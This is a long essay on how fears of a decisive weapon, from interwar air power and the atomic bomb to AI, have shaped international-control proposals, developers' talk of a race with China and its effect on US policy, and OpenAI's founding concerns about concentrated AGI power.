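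Several governments, including those of France and Spain, presented plans for international control of aviation at the Disarmament Conference in Geneva in 1932 and 1933. Some proposals of the time would have left nations with only light aircraft and put the League of Nations in charge of bombers and large airliners, according to the historian Waqar Zaidi's summary of his research for Cambridge University Press. *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report from February 1933, describes Britain's delegate, Anthony Eden, warning of "stark tragedy" unless governments regulated aviation. The American delegate answered that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable for it. The United States was much harder to bomb than Britain, so it had less reason to accept international control.

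Historians disagree about how much fear had to do with these plans. Holman finds that support for an international air force rose and fell with belief in the knock-out blow and with faith in international law. Zaidi's book, *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), argues that the plans also reflected British enthusiasm for aviation and pride in British air power, not just fear of bombing. Many plans for a world force relied on the proposer's own air force flying an international flag. The book also shows that during the Second World War, British internationalists wanted a strong world authority partly to stop American airlines from spreading, while most American internationalists wanted very little regulation. National interest therefore explains much of what each country meant by international control, even if fear may explain why people wanted it at all.

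### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

In his October 1945 article *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. Almost any country could make muskets, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed, but tanks, battleships and bombers need heavy industry. Orwell counted only five states able to fight a major war in 1939, and three by 1945. He thought that atomic bombs as cheap as bicycles might have ended either civilisation or the centralised police state, but President Truman's remarks suggested that only three or four countries could make them.

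Orwell therefore expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them. They would tacitly agree not to use the bomb on one another, and would use or threaten to use it only against people who could not retaliate. He called this condition a "cold war" and feared it could be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. A balance of power would keep the super-states at peace, but their people would have no hope of revolt.

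This possibility is awkward for anyone who relies on deterrence to prevent tyranny through AI. If MAIM worked, it might stop the United States and China from dominating each other, but it would not protect the citizens of either country from their own government.

Orwell proposed no remedy in the article. In a letter to an American magazine that year, Orwell (1945) wrote that handing the secret of the bomb to Russia would be "carrying trustfulness a bit far." So although he expected a balance between tyrannies, he did not want to hasten it.

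It is unclear whether AI will favour the strong or the weak under Orwell's rule. *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expects AI weapons to be neither, which would give the weak a chance. But the most capable AI systems need enormous data centres, which only a few companies and states can afford. The outcome therefore depends largely on how soon others can build or steal systems that are nearly as good.

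### The Baruch Plan

The philosopher Bertrand Russell began writing about the atomic bomb three days after Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) proposed an international authority that alone could make the bombs. It would take over all uranium supplies and existing bombs, and have enough soldiers to guard them. Nobody could resist it, so wars would cease, apart perhaps from brief revolts that it could easily put down. He called the idea utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would trust the other enough to give up its weapons.

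The American government soon proposed something similar. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, recommended an international agency that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, because inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. They also wanted to keep a balance of power by spreading the plants among many countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants too, and time to respond.

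The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He said in his speech that failure would condemn every man to be "the slave of fear" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*). Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working.

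Soviet leaders had reason to be suspicious. They would have had to open their country to foreign inspectors and stop their own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Americans and their allies had a majority in the United Nations, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have blocked a decision to punish it. Even after giving up its bombs, the United States would still have known how to make more. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. The Americans objected that they would then be disarmed with no way of knowing whether the Soviets were building bombs in secret.

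A better plan than Baruch's might also have failed. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) examines why governments adopted the bomb and then kept it. In his summary of the argument, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall describes Truman as only half persuaded of the need for international control and says Stalin seems never to have considered it. The timing of the Soviet bomb programme supports this view of Stalin. According to the editors of Russell's papers, the Soviet Union sped up the programme after the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, almost a year before Baruch presented his plan. The race had therefore already begun when the plan failed, though the failure removed one chance to end it.

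### Threatening war to get an agreement

Russell thought the American atomic monopoly could be used to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. In August 1945 he wrote that the United States could insist on disarmament everywhere else, and that if this took one or two wars, they would be short. But he expected respect for international justice to stop Washington from trying. That October he proposed that a group of nations form a confederation and give the Soviet Union time to join. If it refused, he thought war would be justified and a pretext would not be hard to find. From 1946 he wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

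He thought the threat was urgent because the monopoly would end. According to *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, a report on a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in 1947, he predicted that the Soviet Union would make new demands once it had a store of bombs, and that a war after that would leave little in Western Europe but a few military outposts. The declining state in Fearon's model reasons the same way.

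Scholars still argue about whether this was a call for preventive war. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says it was not, because Russell always left the Soviet Union a way to avoid being attacked. Blitz contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Perkins (1994) calls Russell's position conditional preventive war and thinks Russell usually expected the Soviets to give in. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell simply called for preventive war.

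Listeners could easily miss the condition, as a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948 shows. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered him arguing that the United States should launch a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Russell had been describing the alternatives if Soviet aggression continued. Lawson answered that Russell plainly expected it to continue. Russell himself made this defence harder when a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. According to The Spectator (1996), he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

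The condition matters morally, but it might not have reassured Stalin much, because he would have had to accept inspectors from a body led by the country threatening to bomb him. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could push Soviet leaders into a position from which they could not safely back down. Blitz, who is sympathetic to Russell, concedes that Russell never dealt with Kennan's argument. Albert Einstein, who also wanted world government, proposed founding one without the Soviet Union and leaving it free to join later. That would have avoided an ultimatum but done little to stop the Soviets from building a bomb.

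In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American writer James Burnham predicted that a few super-states run by managers would divide the world, and Orwell took his picture of the post-war world partly from this book. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), Burnham argued that civilisation could survive only if one power had a monopoly of atomic weapons, and that the United States should build a world empire to secure that monopoly, since otherwise the communists would. Russell hoped that the United States would use its lead to create an international authority, but Burnham went further and wanted the American empire itself to be that authority.

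After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the threat became much more dangerous to make. Russell still supported hydrogen bombs as a deterrent for a few years, until tests in the mid-1950s showed how destructive they were. He had already lost friends on the left because of his reputation for wanting war. Bone's *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51* records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements on preventive war as incompatible with being its president.

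### Tyranny without a foreign enemy

The American critic Lewis Mumford worried more about what large technical systems did to the countries that built them than about which country had the bomb. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) distinguished small-scale technology that people control themselves from vast systems that need central command. He traced these systems back to the ancient kingdoms that built the pyramids. The P2P Foundation's *Democratic Technics* reproduces a passage in which he claims that such systems had increasingly cancelled out the political democracy of the last few centuries.

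Attacking a rival does not reduce this danger, and sharing the technology with one reduces it only a little. Mumford wanted people to rebuild technology on a human scale, even if that meant giving up some of its benefits. He thought this would be difficult because people receive abundant goods in return for obeying the central systems. But he also thought that these systems were inherently unstable and that small-scale technologies, though weaker, were more durable. Orwell, by contrast, feared that technological tyranny might last indefinitely.

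van Munster and Sylvest (2014), in *Reclaiming nuclear politics*, group Mumford and the later Russell among the "nuclear realists," thinkers who concluded from the hydrogen bomb that ordinary power politics had become unrealistic. Another member of the group was John Herz, the political scientist who introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950. The nuclear realists did not argue for winning the race. Russell's move from threatening war to campaigning for disarmament shows that the same person can draw opposite conclusions from a fear of the bomb, depending on whether the rival has it yet.

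### When the remedy is the danger

McDougall, and Russell in 1945, saw an irresistible world authority as the solution, but later theorists treated it as a possible source of tyranny. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to leave states unrestrained, but that a world state with a monopoly on them could become despotic. He preferred a union modeled on the early American one, in which states restrain one another and no one stands above them. He also thought nuclear weapons had already concentrated power inside democracies, since a president may have only minutes to decide whether to use them and cannot wait for a legislature.

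In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could end arms races, because it would have no rivals. But if it turned out badly, no outside power could correct it. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession struggles and the example of freer and richer neighbours had weakened past totalitarian states. Better surveillance and longer lives for rulers could reduce succession struggles, and a world government would have no neighbours. He therefore opposed world government as a remedy for other global dangers.

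The same objection has come up in AI policy. According to New Humanist, a group of researchers proposed in 2024 that governments monitor the computing power used to train advanced models, and warned in the same report that such monitoring could entrench authoritarian regimes. The investor Peter Thiel called the idea a blueprint for totalitarianism. Thiel has invested in several AI companies and so gains from lighter regulation, but the researchers had raised the concern themselves.

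Each remedy therefore has its own drawback. Threatening or attacking a rival first may start the war everyone fears. Shared control needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, which someone could capture. A balance of power avoids a single ruler, but it may last only until a crisis or a breakthrough, and it does nothing for people living under a tyrant in the meantime. People who mostly fear extinction tend to accept a powerful authority, while those who mostly fear permanent dictatorship tend to prefer a balance.

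### Which predictions failed

The knock-out blow never came. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians during the Second World War, far fewer than the millions some had feared, and Britain did not surrender. Allied bombers did much more damage to Germany, which fought on until foreign armies occupied it. The theorists correctly predicted that bombers would reach cities but misjudged how people would react.

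Orwell was right that few countries would have the bomb, that the great powers would not use it on each other, and that a long cold war would follow. He was wrong about the bomb's effect on the weak. Dozens of colonies became independent in the next thirty years. North Vietnam outlasted the United States, and Afghan rebels outlasted the Soviet Union. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) notes that he did not foresee the collapse of a super-state. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which were of no use against its own citizens and officials.

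These failures are less reassuring about AI than they look. Bombers and nuclear weapons can destroy a city but can't run it, so a ruler who had them still depended on people who could refuse to obey, as many Soviet soldiers did during the failed coup of August 1991. The loyal AI systems that Stead and Hobbs describe would remove that check. Orwell may have been wrong about the bomb partly because it was poorly suited to controlling a population.

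Russell's prediction is harder to judge. Lawson remembered him saying that once both superpowers had the bomb, a war between them was bound to come sooner or later. No such war has happened, but Rendall thinks deterrence will fail eventually if states rely on it forever. If the chance of a nuclear war were 0.5 percent each year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would be about 67 percent, so the absence of one since 1945 would be unsurprising. The chance of getting through 500 years would be only about 8 percent.

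### Whether the fear changed events

The fear of air power influenced international law. Zaidi notes that Article 45 of the United Nations Charter provides for national air forces to be available for joint action, and *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that Article 43 commits members to negotiate agreements on supplying armed forces. No country has ever concluded such an agreement. Governments accepted the idea in a treaty but were unwilling to give up control of their own forces.

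The fear also affected what governments felt they had to propose. Without the widespread alarm of 1945, Truman would have had little reason to offer international control of the bomb. But the United States and the Soviet Union both went on building bombs, and ordinary distrust is enough to explain that, whether or not either believed the other could rule the world forever. American officials debated preventive war in private and rejected it, and there is little sign that Russell or Burnham made them more willing to fight.

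Rendall suggests why this alarm led to so little control. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies and industries depend on it, and it is hard to give up. Each generation also gets most of the benefits of nuclear deterrence, while later generations bear much of the risk. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not list it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as distant and believe they can do nothing about it.

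Rendall thinks AI may follow the same pattern. If each new system brings large profits and adds only a small chance of disaster, companies and governments may always be tempted to build one more. He thinks fear would be most useful early, before anyone depends on the technology, but the evidence is weakest then and the fewest people are afraid.

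## What AI developers say about power, and what their words have done

Orwell and Russell had no financial interest in the bombs they wrote about, but many of the people who now predict that AI will decide who holds power run companies that build it. They often want something from the governments they warn, such as contracts, lighter regulation or limits on a foreign competitor. Because they speak in public, we can check whether a policy came before or after their statements, and whether officials used the same phrases. It is much harder to find out what officials would have done if the developers had said nothing.

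### Promises of a lasting lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. The essay is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and work, but it also recommends an "entente strategy," which Amodei credited to a RAND draft, according to Transformer. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary chips from its rivals. It would use the threat of military superiority and the offer of a share of AI's economic benefits to give more and more countries reason to side with it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991," in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

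Amodei wanted the lead in order to protect democracy, but a Chinese official could read the same passage as a plan to keep China subordinate forever. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that advocates of racing seldom use the term "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei didn't propose to dominate the world, but permanent military inferiority might not feel very different to a country outside the coalition.

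In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, he argued that tighter export controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the strongest models. He added that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help build better AI. In "The Adolescence of Technology," published a year later, he also worried about democracies using AI against their own citizens and named AI companies among those who might seize power, though he still ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat.

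Leopold Aschenbrenner was blunter in "Situational Awareness" (June 2024). *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, quotes his claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage." He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power supply. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could slow down and use part of that lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack while it was losing, and that the United States could afterwards either frighten China into a safety agreement or disarm it with acceptable losses.

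Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. This gives him a financial interest in the build-out he recommends. But someone who sincerely believed his forecast would make the same investments, so the fund is weak evidence about whether he meant what he wrote.

### Warnings about a rival's victory

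Other statements are about what would happen if the wrong side won. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI, and that there was no third option. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, has said that either America or its adversaries China and Russia will own AI.

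The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that was best at bringing new technology into its armed forces would win. The government was also a Scale AI customer, through a $249 million Pentagon deal from 2022.

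Yet in March 2025 Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which advised against an American bid for monopoly. Someone can want America to stay ahead without wanting it to seek a monopoly, but readers of the advertisement would not have learned that Wang made this distinction.

Warnings like these make a country expect a worse outcome if it loses, which can be enough to start a race in Abraham and colleagues' model. Promising riches to the winner also encourages racing, but it leaves second place tolerable. A government has much less reason to settle for second place if it thinks losing means the end of its country's freedom.

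### Zuckerberg on the balance of power

On 10 August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. In it he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that a few people must control it, and warns of the danger of only one person or business having superintelligence. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would become fairer. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everybody had those skills, people would soon repair their software. He also expects that a single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others.

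His remedy is to give superintelligence to everyone, and he says Meta is the main company trying to do so. He thinks most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and he expects power to shift towards institutions if those labs lead and towards individuals if Meta does. The essay begins by warning against concentrated power, but its argument gives readers a reason to want one company to win.

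PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that the letter uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never the word "advertising", although advertising pays for Meta's computers. Meta would presumably still run the data centres behind everyone's personal superintelligence. It plans to auction extra computing power to users who want more than the free version, so the rich could buy more of it than the poor. This does not make Zuckerberg wrong about monopoly, but wide access to a service is a weaker safeguard if one company can switch it off.

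Zuckerberg does not want the same equality between countries. Rendall and colleagues quote his support for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." They also quote President Trump's version of the forecast, reported in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump did not say what the winner would gain. It could be control of the world or most of the world's software sales, and a losing country would have very different reasons to fear each.

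### From a Chinese plan to American export controls

Transformer traces American alarm about Chinese AI to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon found the alarm useful. When senators questioned Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

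The earliest attempt to promote the idea of a race to AGI seems to have failed. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Industry had a more formal role in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In its final report of 2021, which these executives helped write, the commission said China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The government took only some of the advice.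 The Pentagon's request for AI money a little more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines for making them. WIRED, cited by Transformer, traced much of the work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

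These officials' careers are well documented, but their reasons are less clear. According to Transformer, the controls came partly from a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate irreversibly. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo similarly describes how a general worry about the misuse of AI turned, in 2021 and 2022, into a worry that China might reach AGI first. But in public, the Commerce Department justified the controls by China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that America should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips because so many other technologies depend on them. He was speaking at a summit held by an organisation that Schmidt had founded, which is a loose connection, but his argument did not depend on the idea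 of superintelligence.

The most famous statements about lasting dominance cannot have caused the controls, because Altman's article and the essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei all date from 2024. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and Transformer reports that key officials became more concerned about AGI after that. By January 2025, senior officials firmly believed in a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who had talked privately with Biden's senior officials and concluded that every move aimed to stop China "from beating us to the AI punch." Developers may have helped create this belief, but by then officials had been restricting China's access to chips for more than two years.

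### From the hearings to the Action Plan

Senate hearings offer more direct evidence of developers' influence on politicians. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. One recurring idea it identified was "AI nationalism," which ties America's values and security to letting its companies develop AI freely. Industry witnesses, including Altman, made this connection first, and several senators then took it up. That order suggests influence, though senators who already distrusted China would have found the idea easy to agree with.

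In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, echoing a phrase Altman had reportedly used seven years before. The commission's best-documented link to industry is Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Karp at Palantir and later joined the Trump administration. His presence on a commission of twelve does not prove that the industry got the recommendation it wanted, and the commission can only advise Congress.

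By the time of the 2025 AI Action Plan, AI companies and the US government were influencing each other. In January 2025 Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to write a plan. The government then asked the public for suggestions, so the companies knew its goal when they replied. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that the big AI companies' replies thoroughly adopted this national security framing. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data.

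The Action Plan appeared in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race." Companies had asked for many of its measures, such as fewer regulations and quicker permits. The industry also had ties to the White House. Michael Kratsios, who led the science office that helped write the plan, had joined from Scale AI, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had invested in several AI companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as had Altman personally.

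But not everyone around Trump shared the developers' forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction." Sacks said that winning would mean the world ran on American rather than Chinese technology. Officials with this goal want to sell as much as possible, and they can talk about dominance without expecting anyone to rule permanently. The Action Plan is good evidence that the language of a race reached the government, but much weaker evidence that a fear of permanent subordination did.

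Some officials know the stronger forecast. According to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Vice President JD Vance says he has read "AI 2027," a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which the United States and China race to build AGI. The scenario predicts the race but does not endorse it, and the fact that Vance read it does not show that it changed any policy.

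### Lobbying with the China argument

Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word China to it. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies doing this, citing the rivalry with China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the argument later also served to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls.

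California's bill SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his veto message he mainly objected that it singled out large and expensive models instead of risky uses. The warning about China may therefore have had little to do with his decision.

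Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws have also lost. They ran advertisements that said, as quoted by Lawfare, "we can't let China get the upper hand," but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which has raised more than $100 million and also campaigns against policies that would help China. Spending this much on the argument suggests that its backers were not sure it already worked.

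The argument that America must win the AI race can also support opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to lobby Trump personally to persuade him to allow sales of the H20 chip. Huang argued that China should depend on American chips. A president who accepts that America must win still has to decide which company to believe, and that decision affects China far more than the argument itself does.

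### Whether the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the most detailed case against the claim that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). His article in The Wire China is titled *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. His 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction," argues this at greater length and compares how Western politicians and companies describe the race with how people in China describe AI. *The three main doctrines* quotes the chapter's central passage. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He adds that many of the people who spread them stand to gain from investments or looser rules. He argues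 that the actual race to AGI is between companies that are mostly American.

In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this with "When the chips are down," a study of how technology companies and investors used the story. They trace statements by companies and officials from 2017 onwards through advertisements, testimony, white papers and replies to government consultations, and look at who funded whom, who moved into government and who won contracts. They conclude that industry used the story to promote a wide range of policies, from export controls to military partnerships, and that the story misrepresents Chinese priorities. China's AI+ Initiative, for example, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. One of the co-authors also describes much of this in Transformer.

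This method is good at showing who said what and who benefited, but less good at separating the effect of the words from the effect of money, access or existing hostility to China, because all were present at the same time. A better test would compare policies where companies used the China argument with similar policies where they did not. The Senate's vote on state laws suggests that the results would be mixed.

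Transformer discloses that its own main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also paid for some of the policy research that the article criticises and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Most people on both sides of this debate have financial ties, which are not enough on their own to discredit their arguments.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's most serious charge is that saying China is racing could make it true. If Americans race because they think China is racing, China may conclude that it must race too. Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, told Computer Weekly that calling AI a zero-sum arms race is a self-fulfilling prophecy that "fosters nationalism." Rendall and colleagues, citing "When the chips are down," add that a race would make the two countries more secretive and less able to work together on safety.

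Talk of a race with China could make American developers race even if China isn't racing. If OpenAI skips a safety test because it believes China is close behind, the harm is real even if China is doing something else. For the talk to make China race too, Chinese leaders would have to notice it, take it seriously and change their plans.

### Replies on behalf of the developers

Developers can fairly say that they did not start the rivalry. In the slides for a 2019 talk, *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself quoted two older statements: Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world," and the aim in China's plan of the same year to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. These quotations do not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because Chinese planners can want to be first in an industry without wanting to rule the world, but they make it hard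 to blame the whole rivalry on Silicon Valley.

The danger may also be real. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is about what China is trying to do, and it can't show what superintelligence would let its owner do. If Aschenbrenner is right about the military advantage, China's lack of interest is a mistake that its leaders could correct quickly, and a Chinese company might build superintelligence without instruction from the state.

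If the developers believe their own forecasts, staying silent would be worse than speaking, because the public would learn about a possible concentration of power only after the companies and the security agencies had prepared for it. This is a strong reason to publish the forecasts, but a much weaker one for adding that China is racing or that the answer is to give the speaker's company what it wants.

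Governments also have their own analysts, who need not accept a chief executive's claims. The intelligence official who looked at Altman's claim in 2017 dismissed it, and Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. But outsiders find it difficult to check what companies know about their unreleased systems. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had both privileged information and a stake in competition. Government experts on AI are also not fully independent of the debate, since several came from the same few research centres that had spread the idea of a race.

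### Reactions in China

There is little public evidence that anyone in China changed course because of what American developers said. The clearest report of a reaction comes from Samm Sacks, who was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the Action Plan came out. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If others had the same experience, American talk may have weakened the Chinese officials and researchers most inclined to restraint. But this is one remark, reported by one American, about a government document rather than a developer's essay.

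A few other people with ties to China, none of whom makes Chinese policy, have commented on the language. In CKGSB's *The digital race*, an interview in a Chinese business school's journal, the interviewee, who wrote a book on the digital rivalry, cites the plan's title as evidence that technology has become "the battlefield itself." By contrast, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, by Babic and Wong (2026), who teach at the University of Hong Kong, calls the "AI race" a misnomer.

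Chinese interest in superintelligence may be growing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about it. This was more than a year after Aschenbrenner's essay, so the idea could have spread from America. It could equally have come from the rapid improvement of the models, which Chinese engineers can see for themselves.

Some Chinese government actions that look like responses have other explanations. Three days after the Action Plan came out, China announced its own plan for governing AI worldwide. Hine, in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, reads this as a challenge to Washington to join in or look obstructive, but China presented the plan at a conference it had scheduled long before. Earlier that year, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines*, China had for security reasons told leading figures in its AI industry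 to avoid travelling to the United States. A government might do this to protect trade secrets, whether or not anyone in America had mentioned superintelligence.

The reaction to American export controls is much easier to see. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures make each other harsher, and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Beijing had reason to respond to the loss of advanced chips whatever it thought of the essays. The controls began two years before the best-known essays appeared, so if developers' words have made China compete harder, they probably did so mainly by helping to keep the controls in place.

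## How fear of an AI dictatorship shaped competition between AI companies

Private emails show that fear of one company or person controlling AGI helped to create OpenAI, and that two years later the same fear helped to divide its founders. The emails became public through Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company, and *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, reproduces many of them. They give us better evidence of the founders' motives than we have for most AI developers.

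### A counterweight to Google

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company led by Demis Hassabis. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested developing it through a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world.

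A month later Altman proposed using the first general AI for "individual empowerment," which he thought was the safest option because it would spread power widely. But he also proposed that, where it was unclear what would be good for the world, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, two other technology billionaires and himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

OpenAI launched that December. Musk's draft of the announcement promised that the power of AI would not be "overly concentrated," and Altman's draft made a similar promise. The drafts are weaker evidence of the founders' motives than they seem, because Musk wrote in the same email that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people.

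The emails about pay are more convincing. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, after hearing that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. When OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman asked in February 2016 how much to offer new researchers, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind." He added that a DeepMind victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Musk was writing privately to two colleagues, and he was agreeing to spend more money because of what he feared.

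Musk's fear is poor evidence of what Hassabis intended. Three days earlier, he had written that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Someone who follows that rule will often race harder than the facts justify, as the United States did when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

The founders were also less committed to spreading the technology than their announcement implied. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished technology but that OpenAI did not have to share the science, and Musk agreed.

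### The need for money and the quarrel over control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders realised they would need far more computing power than they had expected. OpenAI (2024) published their emails from this period to defend itself against Musk, so the selection favours the company. In July Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage," partly through exclusive access to a start-up's new chips. OpenAI had been founded to stop Google from getting too far ahead, but it now sought a large lead of its own, which would have given Hassabis reason to fear it if he had read the email.

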